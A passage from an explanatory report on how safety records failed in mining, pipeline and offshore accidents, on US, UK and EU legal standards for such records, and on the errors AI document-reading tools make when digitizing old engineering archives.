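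To check the status, someone had to go to the well and look at the valve, or test the line for pressure. After the explosion, Colorado's governor ordered operators to inspect and pressure-test such lines within 1,000 feet of occupied buildings, and Anadarko shut down 3,000 wells as a precaution.

### One coal seam drawn as two at Gretley

Abandoned coal mines often fill with water. Anyone digging nearby has to know where the old tunnels end, but nobody can survey a flooded mine, so engineers rely on old plans. On 14 November 1996, miners at the Gretley Colliery in New South Wales cut into the flooded Young Wallsend Colliery. The water pushed a machine weighing at least 35 tonnes back 17.5 metres and drowned four men. Gretley's approved plan showed the old mine more than 100 metres away, but it was 7 or 8 metres away when that night's shift began.

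The mistake began with an old plan that showed the Young Wallsend tunnels in black and red, with no legend. Someone later made two tracings from it, one titled "Top Seam" that showed only the black tunnels and one titled "Bottom Seam" that showed only the red ones. Gretley was digging in the top seam, so its staff measured their distance from the black tunnels. But the two colors recorded two surveys of the same seam, so the red tunnels were in the top seam as well, and they extended more than 100 metres further east and west than the black ones.

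In *Report of a formal investigation*, Staunton, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the state's Department of Mineral Resources had made the tracings without reasonable care. A file in the State Archives explained the colors, and the department's register of abandoned mines referred to that file. The old plan also bore a pencil note that put the red tunnels in the top seam, but it was so faint that investigators needed infrared light to read it. Staunton was reluctant to condemn anyone for missing the note, but he thought a competent surveyor should have looked for more evidence either way, because the plan gave no basis for deciding which color belonged to which seam.

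The error then spread from the tracings to other documents. In 1985 the department sent another agency a new map that repeated it. Geological reports and the certified plan of a neighboring mine also showed the old tunnels, without naming their sources. Staunton noted that these documents agreed with one another and that this might have reassured a surveyor. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were accurate, because documents copied from one mistaken tracing would also agree.

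Gretley's surveyor, Michael Murray, drew the old mine on the colliery's plan. Staunton was not persuaded that Murray or anyone else at the mine had looked at the original plan, even though a line at the foot of both tracings referred to it. His finding is a reasonable inference, because investigators found no copy of the original in the survey office and no notes of any historical research. But the inquiry had no first-hand account from Murray, and one witness remembered seeing him in 1993 with a plan that resembled the original.

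Everyone else relied on earlier work. The mine manager who applied for permission to dig there saw only the two tracings and accepted Murray's guarantee. His successor assumed that certified plans were correct and that any error would be no more than "a handful of metres". The department, as regulator, then approved the application without checking the position of the old mine, because the colliery's surveyor had certified the plan. That plan repeated the department's own earlier mistake.

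The company argued that the industry's usual precaution was enough. Mines had to drill test holes ahead when they came within 50 metres of old workings, and no plan error that led to flooding in New South Wales had exceeded 26 metres. Staunton rejected this because the size of past errors does not limit the next one. The manager had left a 50-metre barrier but measured it from the wrong tunnels, so the drilling rule never seemed to apply. A senior inspector told the inquiry that, with a plan this doubtful, the company should have started drilling 150 to 200 metres away.

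Staunton also thought that a formal risk assessment would very likely have exposed the problem, since "it only needed one individual to enquire about the source documents". That is easier to believe in hindsight, and he acknowledged that miners had died at Moura, another Australian mine, despite its use of risk assessment.

### Quecreek's missing final map

On 24 July 2002, miners at the Quecreek mine in Pennsylvania also cut into flooded workings. The water trapped nine of them for more than three days before rescuers brought them all out alive through a drilled shaft. The mine's map showed the abandoned Harrison No. 2 mine about 450 feet from where the water broke through.

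In *Report of Investigation*, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's (MSHA's) account of the accident, Brady, Tinney and colleagues (2003) blamed an undated and uncertified map. Musser Engineering, which prepared the mine's permit application, had found several maps of Harrison No. 2 and chosen the one that showed the most tunnels. It came from Consolidation Coal (Consol), which owned coal in the area. The engineer who certified the permit map believed the Consol map was final, partly because there was "no information available anywhere to dispute it". But it showed Harrison No. 2 only up to 1960, and mining there had continued until late 1963.

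A dated map could have raised doubts, and a federal repository had one from 1957. The repository had photographed it in two frames, one with the tunnels and the other with the title and date. Someone had filed the title frame under the name of a different mine. The repository's search results also displayed only the last six characters of each 17-character document code, so the two frames appeared to have the same number. Musser obtained the frame with the tunnels but not the one with the date. RAG software can similarly separate a drawing's title block from its table of values.

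With the date, engineers could have compared the maps with the old mine's production reports. MSHA's investigators did this after the accident. They measured how much the mine had grown between the 1957 map and the Consol map, compared that area with the coal produced since 1957, and found that about 1 million square feet of mining was missing. The seam averaged 44 inches thick. Using a common estimate of 1,800 tons of coal per acre-foot, and 43,560 square feet to the acre, the missing area would have held:

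(1,000,000 ÷ 43,560) × (44 ÷ 12) × 1,800 ≈ 152,000 tons

The old mine's owner reported about 169,000 tons for 1961 to 1963, the three years missing from the map. The two figures are close for such a rough estimate. Musser's engineers said that production records were not part of their normal search and would not have helped without a recent dated map. The investigators agreed that the comparison required at least one recent date, but a complete copy of the 1957 map would have provided one.

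Musser chose to leave a coal barrier of 200 feet, where the state required 98. The investigators found that Musser chose the figure so that the rules on drilling ahead would not apply. Drilling was one of the few checks that didn't depend on the map. Engineers who certified later versions of the mine map did not recheck the old mine's position because others had already certified it. Pennsylvania didn't require a certified final map before granting a permit, according to EHS Today's *Pennsylvania Releases Final Quecreek Mine Accident Report*.

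Investigators found a copy of the final map, dated 1964, at a coal heritage center. A former state mine inspector and then his survivors had kept it until June 2002, a month before the accident. The map did not show the small room that the Quecreek miners had broken into, and its elevations were about 28 feet too high. But the missing room was only about 30 feet across, so a 200-foot barrier measured from the map would still have kept the miners well away.

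Consol had the final map too. In 2004 its staff came across maps in a storage closet, in a box marked "Casselman River" after the subject of an unrelated pollution inquiry. A handwritten note on the maps began "DO NOT DESTROY" and identified them as the final survey. MSHA's *Quecreek Report of Investigation Addendum 2* reports that Consol had no company-wide index of its documents, and concludes that the company would probably not have found the maps even if they had been in its offices when Musser asked. For years, the failed search had made it look as if no final map survived.

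MSHA also criticized the decision to carry on without a certified final map. It said the companies could have drilled to find the edge of the old mine or pumped the water out.

### Two permits for one pump on Piper Alpha

Explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) reviews the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid made mostly of propane. Pump A was out of service for work that had not yet started. Under a separate permit, workers had removed its pressure relief valve, which was installed one floor above the pump, and had probably covered the opening with a metal plate.

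At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the night shift couldn't restart it. The operators knew that the planned work on pump A had not begun, so trying to start that pump was reasonable given the information they had. They were "unaware of the fact that a safety valve had been removed", according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. Condensate leaked around the plate and ignited at about 22:00. Cullen thought that as little as 30 kilograms might have escaped before the first explosion.

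Each permit could have been accurate and still have misled the operators, because neither referred to the other. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade instead of by location. To find all the work affecting pump A, an operator would have had to look through the permits of every trade that might have worked on it. Looking at the pump would probably not have helped either, because the plate was not easy to see from there, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*.

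The operator, Occidental, had a procedure that should have passed on the information. Maintenance and production staff were supposed to inspect the work site and sign off the permit together. But both groups were busy at the end of a shift, and maintenance workers got used to signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or safety office. The lead production operators didn't review suspended permits at the shift change.

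Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate and that staff did not follow it, had too little training in it and did not monitor it properly. The company had treated "the absence of feedback on problems as an indication that all was well", according to Oil & Gas Journal (1990). It had also been warned less than a year earlier, when a contractor's death on the same platform exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the shift handovers.

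Little physical evidence survived, so this account of the leak is only the most likely explanation. The permits explain the first explosion better than they explain the number of deaths. The fire pumps were on manual control and nobody could reach them, while two neighboring platforms kept pumping oil that fed the fire.

### What a better search tool might have changed

Most of these accidents involved more than one kind of record failure. The table lists five, with an estimate of what a better search tool could have done about each. The estimates are inferences, since no investigation tested such a tool.

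| Record failure | Examples | Likely effect of a better search tool (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The "Top Seam" tracing at Gretley; "seamless" pipe at San Bruno | Could have made the error look more certain by finding several copies of it |
| Missing document | The pipeline documentation at Firestone; a work order for the sensing lines at Merrimack Valley | Could have changed nothing, unless it reported the gap and someone followed it up |
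| Outdated version | The Consol map at Quecreek | Could have helped if its index included the final map; otherwise, could have made the old map look final |
| Lost link between documents | The permits on Piper Alpha; the two frames of the 1957 map at Quecreek | Could have helped if its index included both documents and it recognized the connection |
| Record available but not consulted | The original plan at Gretley; the 2015 notice at Merrimack Valley | Could have helped if someone had asked the right question |

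Gretley is the accident where an AI tool seems most likely to have done harm. A surveyor would naturally have searched for the top seam of the Young Wallsend Colliery. The mistaken tracing had almost those words in its title, while the original plan had no legend naming the seams, so the tracing would probably have ranked higher. An AI summary could then have reported that several sources agreed. To help, the tool would have had to trace the documents back to the original plan and point out that nothing on it supported the tracing's title. The file that solved the puzzle was in a separate archive, so the tool could have found it only if someone had scanned and indexed it.

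At Merrimack Valley, an AI tool's answer would have depended heavily on the question. An accurate summary of the work package would have left out the sensing lines because the package did. A manager who asked "What could go wrong if we disconnect this main?" would have been more likely to get the 2015 notice. Even then, a tool that followed the notice literally might have said that the work didn't need to involve the measurement and regulation department, because it was more than 25 feet from a station.

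On Piper Alpha, both permits existed and were on the platform, but a search for "pump A" could have missed the second permit if it gave only the valve's number. A register that linked every valve to its pump would have been more dependable than a search by meaning. The first explosion also came only about 15 minutes after pump B failed, so the operators would have needed the warning before they tried to start pump A, without having to think to search for it.

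At Quecreek, a search tool's results would have depended heavily on which records its index covered. A tool that searched only the federal repository might have reunited the two halves of the 1957 map, allowing the comparison with production records. It could not have found the final map in Consol's closet or in the inspector's family papers. Answering "no later map exists" would have repeated the engineers' mistake, while "no later map found in this repository" would have been accurate and left open the question of whether to drill.

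At Firestone, a tool's report would not have been enough, however it was worded. The tool could have accurately reported that it found no record of an active line near the house, even though the line there was full of gas.

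## What the law requires of a safety record, and of AI that handles it

An operator that uses an AI tool to find a document still has to decide whether the document is good enough to rely on. For gas transmission pipelines, US regulators ask whether it is traceable, verifiable and complete. US nuclear plants and tall residential buildings in England have different standards. All three sets of rules put the duty on the operator or owner, whatever software it uses.

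### How the standard entered US pipeline law

The phrase came from the NTSB's January 2011 recommendation to PG&E after the San Bruno explosion. On 10 January 2011 the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), issued an advisory bulletin telling all operators that the records behind their pressure limits had to meet the same standard, and added a fourth word, "reliable". Regulators use advisory bulletins to explain what they expect, but the bulletins do not create new legal duties.

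A year later Congress ordered PHMSA to make operators verify the records that support the pressure limits of gas transmission lines, mainly in populated areas. To prepare operators, PHMSA published a second bulletin in the Federal Register (2012) that defined the three original words and gave examples of each.

PHMSA brought back the word "reliable" in its 2016 proposal for a binding rule. Industry groups objected, and so did the Gas Pipeline Advisory Committee, whose members come from government, industry and the public. Members pointed out that the NTSB had never used the word, and the committee discussed the risk that changing the standard would disrupt work operators were already doing. PHMSA dropped the word from the rule.

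*Pipeline Safety* (2019), PHMSA's final rule, added the words "traceable, verifiable, and complete" to federal regulations from July 2020. The definitions are in the preamble, the explanation printed before a rule's legal text. The requirement is therefore binding on operators, but PHMSA's definitions are guidance. The rule affects many old lines. By PHMSA's count, about 168,000 of the country's 301,000 miles of onshore gas transmission pipeline predate the 1970 requirement for a pressure test.

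### What each word means

PHMSA does not treat every document as a record. A document becomes one only if it is traceable, verifiable and complete.

A record is traceable if someone can clearly link it to original information about a pipeline segment. PHMSA's examples are pipe mill records, purchase requisitions and as-built documents that give the pipe's strength, seam type, wall thickness and diameter. PHMSA warns that records copied from originals may contain errors, and that the operator should often check them against supporting documents. PG&E's survey sheets and GIS were both such copies.

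A record is verifiable only if a separate document confirms it. For example, pressure charts or field logs can confirm the contract specifications for a pressure test, and a laboratory test on a piece of the pipe can confirm a purchase order. A sworn statement generally counts only as supporting evidence, and the witness must have signed it at the time of the test. The 2012 bulletin accepted a statement from anyone with reason to be familiar with the test, but in 2019 PHMSA narrowed this to a qualified person who had watched the test.

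A complete record shows that someone finalized it, usually with a signature, date or stamp. A pressure test record should also identify the segment, the tester, the duration, the test medium (such as water), the temperatures, the pressure readings and any relevant elevations. It is incomplete if it shows only that a test failed and restarted, with no clear result, or if nobody can tie it to an individual segment.

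PHMSA applies all three words to a mill test report, also called a mill certificate. The report's date must fit the period of construction, or a work order or project number must connect the report to the pipe in the ground. A purchase specification, project specification or alignment sheet must agree with the report. The mill, supplier or testing laboratory must have signed or stamped it.

Agreement with an alignment sheet is a weaker check than PHMSA implies by describing it as verification by independent records. PG&E's alignment sheets contained the same error as its GIS.

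An original document can be wrong too. PHMSA notes that the accounting voucher behind PG&E's records gave the pipe's grade as X52, a stronger grade than the X42 in the GIS. An engineer who traced the grade to the voucher and used it in the design-pressure formula would have got 650 psi instead of 525.

Industry groups wanted PHMSA to accept a single document if it contained everything necessary. PHMSA replied in its *Second Batch of Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for the Final Rule* (2023) that one consolidated document can be enough, but that a mill test report listing every property still needs a number or description linking it to the pipeline. These answers are not binding, but an operator that follows them will probably be able to show that it complies.

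### What operators must do when records fall short

The binding duty is in section 192.624 of the pipeline regulations. eCFR's *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation*, part of the government's online edition, gives the text as of 6 August 2026. Operators must reconfirm the pressure limit of two groups of onshore steel transmission lines:

- lines whose pressure test records are not traceable, verifiable and complete, if they are in a built-up area or a "high consequence area", broadly a place where a rupture could harm many people
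- grandfathered lines in the same areas, and in some less populated ones, if their pressure limit stresses the steel to at least 30 percent of its minimum yield strength.

The first group was originally wider, because the rule as published in 2019 could have required reconfirmation when other records were missing, such as those used to calculate design pressure. Four industry associations asked PHMSA to limit the requirement to missing pressure test records, and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2020) did so on the grounds that a good test record is enough to establish a pressure limit. A line with such a record but no evidence of its wall thickness therefore doesn't need reconfirmation. The operator still has to establish the thickness if it needs the figure to evaluate a defect or plan a repair.

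The regulation allows six methods of reconfirmation. An operator can test the pipe under pressure, lower the limit, replace the pipe, or carry out an engineering critical assessment, a detailed analysis of whether flaws could make the pipe fail. If a rupture would affect only a small area, the operator can lower the limit by less and add patrols and leak surveys. It can also propose another technology by notifying PHMSA in advance.

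Under the standard method of lowering the limit, the operator takes the highest pressure the line sustained in the five years before October 2019 and divides it by at least 1.25. A line that had sustained 400 psi could then run at no more than 320 psi. Operators must finish half of the affected mileage by 3 July 2028 and, in most cases, the rest by 2 July 2035.

An operator that is missing a pipe's yield strength doesn't always have to test the steel. If it has set the line's pressure limit using the default yield strength of 24,000 psi, PHMSA counts that as a traceable, verifiable and complete record of yield strength. This is a loose use of those words, since nothing connects the default to the actual pipe. But it is reasonable as a safety rule, because the default is low and the operator has documented using it. A "typical" strength suggested by an AI tool would not count as such a record,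 even if it were closer to the true value.

PHMSA may also require less physical testing. In April, its *Pipeline Safety* (2026) proposed deleting a sentence that requires operators to test pipe they cut out during a reconfirmation pressure test. PHMSA said it had wanted these tests only when material records were missing. The sentence was still in the regulation in August. Deleting it would give operators one less chance to discover that a record that looks good describes the wrong steel.

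### The dispute over old pressure tests

Federal regulations have listed the contents of a pressure test record since 1970. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations covers the names of the operator, the responsible employee and any test company, as well as the test medium, pressure and duration. It also covers the pressure readings, significant changes in elevation, and any leaks or failures and what the operator did about them.

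In October 2022, PHMSA suggested in a letter of interpretation that tests from before 1970 need the same details, which would have forced many operators to reconfirm lines with older or sparser records. In July 2025, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025) called the letter an error and amended section 192.624 so that the list of details applies only to tests conducted under the federal testing rules. PHMSA described the amendment as a technical correction and issued it without first asking for comments.

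Its main argument was that Congress has barred PHMSA from applying a new standard for initial testing to existing pipelines, and PHMSA considers the list part of such a standard. The American Gas Association's *Comments in Response to Direct Final Rule* (2025) adds an argument based on the rule's history. The 2016 proposal referred to the list in connection with tests under the federal rules, and the advisory committee later backed wording about the records needed "at the time of construction". But PHMSA left those words out in 2019 and required records "including records required by" the section that contains the list. The association concedes that PHMSA never fully explained the change, and it reads "including" as introducing an example, not a condition for every pipeline.

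The advisory committee considered a reasonable answer to the legal argument when it discussed PHMSA's powers. On this view, a duty to keep records relevant to current operation does not dictate how a line was designed or built, so the ban on retroactive standards would not apply. The engineering objection is that a test record with no duration or pressure readings is weak evidence of a pipe's strength, however old the record is. The association's practical point still has some force, because operators had planned on the understanding that old tests could count, and a stricter reading would make them reconfirm lines whose records are otherwise good.

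The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, petitioned PHMSA on 31 July 2025 to reconsider and delay the amendment. In August, PHMSA opened the amendment and the petition to public comment until 8 September, in a notice also titled *Pipeline Safety* (2025). The amendment was due to take effect on 9 October 2025, and eCFR shows the new wording in August 2026, so the petition had not overturned it by then.

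It is hard to judge how much pipeline the dispute affects. Shortly before the petition, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) asked PHMSA how many miles of pipeline in each congressional district lack pressure test records. Those figures would show how large the wider problem is, but not how many miles have an old test record that lacks some of the listed details.

Records of old tests still have to be traceable, verifiable and complete. PHMSA promised guidance on what that standard means for old tests but did not put a shorter list in the regulation. PG&E's unsupported entry for a 1961 test on Segment 180 would presumably still fail the standard. An AI tool that sorts test records would have to establish each test's date before applying the list. If its index included the 2022 letter without marking it as withdrawn, the tool could also give engineers the old interpretation.

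### Applying the three words to AI output

Neither section 192.624 nor PHMSA's definitions mention AI. The analysis below applies their wording to three kinds of AI output, and a regulator could take a different view.

An AI summary of a pressure test would not count as a record of the test. Even a person's sworn statement is only supporting evidence, and only if that person watched the test and signed the statement at the time. A model summarizing the test 60 years later meets neither condition. The summary can help an engineer find the test chart, which is the evidence. An operator that keeps the summary on file should attach the cited pages, label the summary as AI-generated and name the person who checked it against those pages.

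A value that a model has extracted from a scan has a better claim to being traceable, because it is a kind of transcription, and PHMSA allows transcribed information if the operator treats it with care. Suppose a tool reads 0.375 inch from the 1956 drawing of segment 114. To make the value traceable, the operator should link the database entry to the exact place on the scanned drawing and to evidence that the drawing belongs to that segment. A mill certificate or purchase order could then verify the value. Having a second AI model read the same drawing would only check the transcription.

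Whether the record is complete depends on the drawing and on who signed, dated or stamped it. Storing the software version and the name of the person who accepted the value would also be sensible, although PHMSA's definitions don't require either. With all this attached, the entry could support a calculation for the original pipe. It would still be wrong for the 1988 replacement, so the operator also needs to search for later changes.

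A model's statement that no record exists cannot meet the standard, because there is no original to trace it to. It is at most evidence that a search took place. To make it useful, the operator should attach the date of the search, the queries, a list of the collections searched, a description of any material not scanned or indexed, and any measurements of how often the tool misses documents.

The consequences of a false "no record" depend on which record the tool overlooked. If it was a valid pressure test, the operator may pay for another test or lower the pressure unnecessarily, which is expensive but errs on the side of safety. If it was a repair, a replacement or a failed test, the operator may keep running the line at too high a pressure. PHMSA advises a more conservative approach when records are "unknown or unknowable". Here that would mean treating the question as open until someone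 has searched another way or examined the pipe.

The 2012 bulletin also advises operators to consult their regulator before they use "alternative or non-traditional technologies" to determine a pressure limit. PHMSA was mainly thinking of ways to examine pipe, but an operator that plans to base pressure limits on thousands of AI-extracted values would still do well to consult its regulator before the work starts. If the regulator rejected the method later, all of those limits could be in doubt.

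### Nuclear quality records

US nuclear law requires a quality assurance program that includes records, rather than setting a three-word test for individual documents. Appendix B to the NRC's 10 CFR Part 50 lists the program's 18 criteria, which cover the equipment that prevents or limits accidents.

Criterion XVII requires a plant to keep enough records to provide evidence of work that affects quality. Inspection and test records must identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the results, whether the results were acceptable, and what the plant did about any deficiencies. All records must be identifiable and retrievable, so a search tool would be useful at a plant with a poorly labelled archive, like Diablo Canyon. An AI summary of an inspection would not replace the inspection record, particularly if it left out the inspector's name or the action taken.

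Criterion VI, on document control, requires authorized people to review and approve procedures, drawings and any changes before the plant issues them. It does not distinguish between human and software drafts, so an AI-written procedure needs the same approval as any other.

Under Section 50.9, any information that a licence holder gives the NRC, or that the rules require it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. The section has no exception for software errors, so a plant that copied a false AI-generated statement into a licence application would be responsible for it. A summary with no false sentences could also cause a breach, for example by omitting a failed test that the NRC would have wanted to know about.

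Under the same section, a licence holder that identifies information with significant implications for public health and safety must notify the NRC within two working days, unless another reporting rule already covers it. A better search tool might therefore find a forgotten document that the plant then has to report. This would be good for safety, but the plant needs someone who can recognize the document's importance, and a procedure for what that person does next.

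These requirements long predate modern AI, and their wording may change because a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026. A plant writing rules for an AI tool should work from the current text of Part 50, not from older training material.

### England's golden thread

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a residential block in London, killed 72 people. Combustible cladding helped the fire spread, and for most of the night the fire brigade had no plans of the building's interior. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed building regulations for the government after the fire, recommended a "golden thread", a digital record of a building's design, construction and later changes, kept throughout the building's life.

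The Building Safety Act 2022 and the regulations under it made this a legal duty in England. Among occupied buildings, the duty applies to those that contain at least two homes and are either at least 18 metres tall or have at least seven storeys. During construction, the client commissioning the work must make sure that the information exists. It then passes to those responsible for the finished building, who must keep it in digital form, secure, accurate and up to date, and make it available to the people who need it.

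PHMSA's pipeline standard tests whether a document is good evidence of something that happened, such as a pressure test in 1965, while the golden thread requires a current description of the building. The 1956 drawing of segment 114 might meet PHMSA's standard but fail the golden thread's, because it doesn't show the later replacement. Under the golden thread, outdated information from an AI tool is as serious a problem as unsupported information.

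### Rules and guidance that mention AI

The main legal duties for safety records apply to work done with AI, even though they do not mention it. Most of the documents in which nuclear and energy regulators mention AI are not binding.

| Rules or guidance | Legal status | Mentions AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 192.624 on gas pipeline pressure limits | Binding | No |
| PHMSA's bulletins, definitions and FAQs on records | Guidance | No |
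| Appendix B and section 50.9 on nuclear records | Binding | No |
| Golden thread legislation in England | Binding | No |
| The NRC's AI strategic plan (2023) and its joint paper with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators (2024) | Not binding | Yes |
| Guidance on AI from Ofgem, the British energy regulator (2025) | Guidance | Yes |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, with duties starting on different dates | Yes |

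The NRC's strategic plan is mostly about preparing the agency to review uses of AI. It ranks those uses by autonomy, from tools that help a person make a decision to systems that act alone. A records search would be near the bottom of this scale. Its low rank is a poor guide to how much checking it needs, because a tool with no autonomy can still give an engineer the wrong wall thickness. The 2024 joint paper is more helpful because it also considers how serious a failure would be. It sets out principles for developers and operators but does not specify how accurate a search or summary has to be.

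The EU AI Act has the strictest requirements, but they may not cover tools that handle records. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure. A tool that only finds old drawings for an engineer does not fit that description well. The Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, if they pose no significant risk.

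An AI tool that handles these records might still count as a safety component, because the Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, and a wrong pressure limit could do that. The argument is stronger for a tool that fills in values that another program uses to calculate the limit, with no engineer in between. An operator in the EU should therefore classify each use separately, even if the same software performs all of them.

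The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties in this area, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Operators should check the amended text of the Act before planning around either date.

Where the high-risk duties apply, the supplier has to manage risks, document the system, make it suitably accurate, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The organization using the system has to assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for infrastructure records, because an engineer may question an AI-extracted value decades after it entered the database. US pipeline operators already have to keep pressure reconfirmation records for the life of the line.

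## Scanning old documents without adding errors

An AI tool can't find a pressure test chart that hasn't been scanned, and it can mislead an engineer if software has misread the chart's 400 psi as 40. Preparing an old archive takes six steps: listing the boxes and files, scanning them, recognizing the text, reading tables and drawings, attaching dates and revision numbers, and linking each page to its asset. An error at one step usually carries through to the later ones, and if it reaches an answer, it looks like any other fact.

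### Listing and scanning the files

Without an inventory, nobody can later tell whether a missing document never existed or was never scanned. Under the US rules for digitizing federal records, reproduced in Lexaris' *36 CFR Part 1236*, a project plan identifies the records, their estimated volume, media types, date range and any existing indexes. The rules don't bind private pipeline companies, but an operator can use the same list. The operator should also record a page count for each folder and note anything it left out, such as the unofficial record books that employees kept at Merrimack Valley.

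Software that sorts large archives also makes mistakes. *BLUEPRINT* (Seefried, Eldegaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for 770,000 old engineering files with little or no information about their contents. Its sorting software recognized 97.7% of the drawings in a test set. At that rate, it would mistake about 3,800 of the archive's roughly 166,000 drawings for ordinary text documents and never check them for a revision block.

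During scanning, pages stick together, corners fold over and small marks disappear. eCFR's *Digitization standards* requires federal agencies to capture every page and all the information in the source records. According to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, the minimum resolution for modern paper text is 300 pixels per inch, and agencies can use a higher resolution to capture fine detail.

Even a good scan can lose detail because many AI models shrink large images before reading them. At 300 pixels per inch, a decimal point half a millimeter wide is about 6 pixels across. If a model shrinks a 36-inch-wide drawing from 10,800 pixels to 2,000, the point is about one pixel across and may vanish. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) names such shrinking as a likely cause of errors on plant diagrams. An operator can avoid this by cutting each drawing into sections and giving the model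 one at a time at full resolution.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) measured the effect of image quality by testing 58 models on three versions of each of 1,475 generated pages: a clean image, one with simulated damage such as aging and photocopying, and one recaptured with a phone or screenshot. Average scores fell by 3.3 points out of 100 with simulated damage and by 11.6 with recapture. The content was identical, so the image caused the drop, and rescanning a bad page is often a better first step than correcting its text.

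Operators should keep the paper originals until they have checked the scans. The eCFR section *Validating digitization* requires federal agencies to confirm that scans are good enough to replace the originals.

### Recognizing the text

Operators can convert scanned pages to text with traditional OCR software or with vision-language models, which generate text from an image, guided partly by which words usually follow one another. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) compared both kinds on 175 mostly typewritten pages from microfilm of Uruguay's military dictatorship. These pages are closer to a power plant's microfiche than most test material is. All 18 configurations tested could run on local computers, so a plant could use them without sending its documents off site.

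The researchers measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. The best configuration, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, had a median error rate of 1.7% per page, compared with 11.9% for Tesseract, a traditional program. But Qwen's mean was 11.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same text over and over.

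The newer models also made errors that are harder to notice. They added names to lists, replaced one person's name with another's, and corrected some of the original spelling mistakes. Many of the substitutions occurred where the page was legible. Where the text was illegible, most models wrote plausible words despite instructions to mark it as unreadable. If a model did this with a blotted wall thickness, it would create an assumed value that looks like a documented one.

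Some operators may want a language model to clean up the OCR text. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) describes a competition for such systems. It says that correction should preserve the source's content, but the scoring favors accurate language over an exact copy of the page. That preference is reasonable for search, but for evidence an operator should also keep the uncorrected reading, with a link to the image.

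Even a low error rate adds up over a whole value. Suppose that software reads each character correctly 99% of the time and that errors are independent. The pipe size "24 x 0.375" has ten characters, counting spaces, so the chance of reading all of it correctly is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

About one such value in ten would contain an error. To get 99.9% of these values right, the software would need to read 99.99% of characters correctly. Real errors cluster on faint or damaged pages rather than occurring independently, so most pages will have fewer errors than this estimate suggests, and a few will have many more.

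### Errors in the fields that matter

If the software misreads one character on a 2,000-character page, the page is still 99.95% accurate. But if that error changes the wall thickness of the 24-inch pipe in segment 114 from 0.375 inch to 0.875 inch, the calculated design pressure rises from 656 psi to 1,531 psi.

*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem on 859 pages of financial documents. Experts marked 9,481 important facts, such as numbers, dates and units, and the researchers checked whether 13 systems reproduced them. The table compares the share of matching words to the accuracy on two kinds of fact.

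| System | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Numbers correct | Monetary units correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 66.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.1% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 97.1% |

Qwen and Claude differ by less than one point in word overlap but by 11 points on numbers. MinerU2.5 read the numbers well but lost almost half the units. Newer models will probably score higher, and pipeline records may produce different errors. An operator choosing between systems would still need separate scores for wall thickness, yield strength, pressure and units.

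The share of correct facts is also a poor measure of how many pages are safe to use. Llama 4 Maverick got 96.9% of the facts right, but experts who reviewed a subset of its pages found at least one critical error on 15.7% of them. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for parts tables in US military repair manuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted 819 of 830 items correctly (98.7%), but 7 of the 50 tables contained at least one error. The checkers looked only at item numbers and descriptions, so there could be more errors in the part numbers and quantities.

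Some test designers now give serious errors more weight. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires its scoring to deduct at least 10 points out of 100 from an otherwise correct page for one critical error, such as a changed amount. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented an entire table of percentages. That output scored 98.6 on an older measure, the same as a correct one, but 58.7 on the new measure. An early version of the new scoring deducted enough points for changing 35 to 3.5 in a table in only 56% of cases, and the developers had to revise the rule.

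On a test of 4,317 pages, the best product scored 90.1 and the best general model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. LlamaIndex makes that product, built the test, and decided how serious each error was, so the ranking warrants some caution. An operator could still use the method and write its own list of critical errors.

### Tables and drawings

In a table, software can read every character correctly and still put a value under the wrong heading. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) reports this problem on forms, where converting a two-dimensional layout into a line of text removes the positions that connect labels to values. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) lists other common faults, including shifted columns, merged cells and swapped decimal separators, which turn 1,234.56 into 1.234,56. These errors often show up as a blank cell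 beside one that contains too much, or as a value very different from the rest of its column.

Models can also misread engineering notation. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports that a model called FD-RL read the thickness range "δ3-δ50" as "53-550". A unit check might catch this error, because few pipes have walls 550 millimeters thick.

On drawings, models read labels much better than symbols and lines. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on building drawings. The best answered up to 95% of questions about printed text correctly. On 120 floor plans, however, the best model counted the doors exactly right on only 39% and the windows on 34%. It counted the bedrooms correctly on 89%, probably because rooms often have printed names. A valve on a plant diagram is more like a door than a bedroom, because a symbol shows its type.

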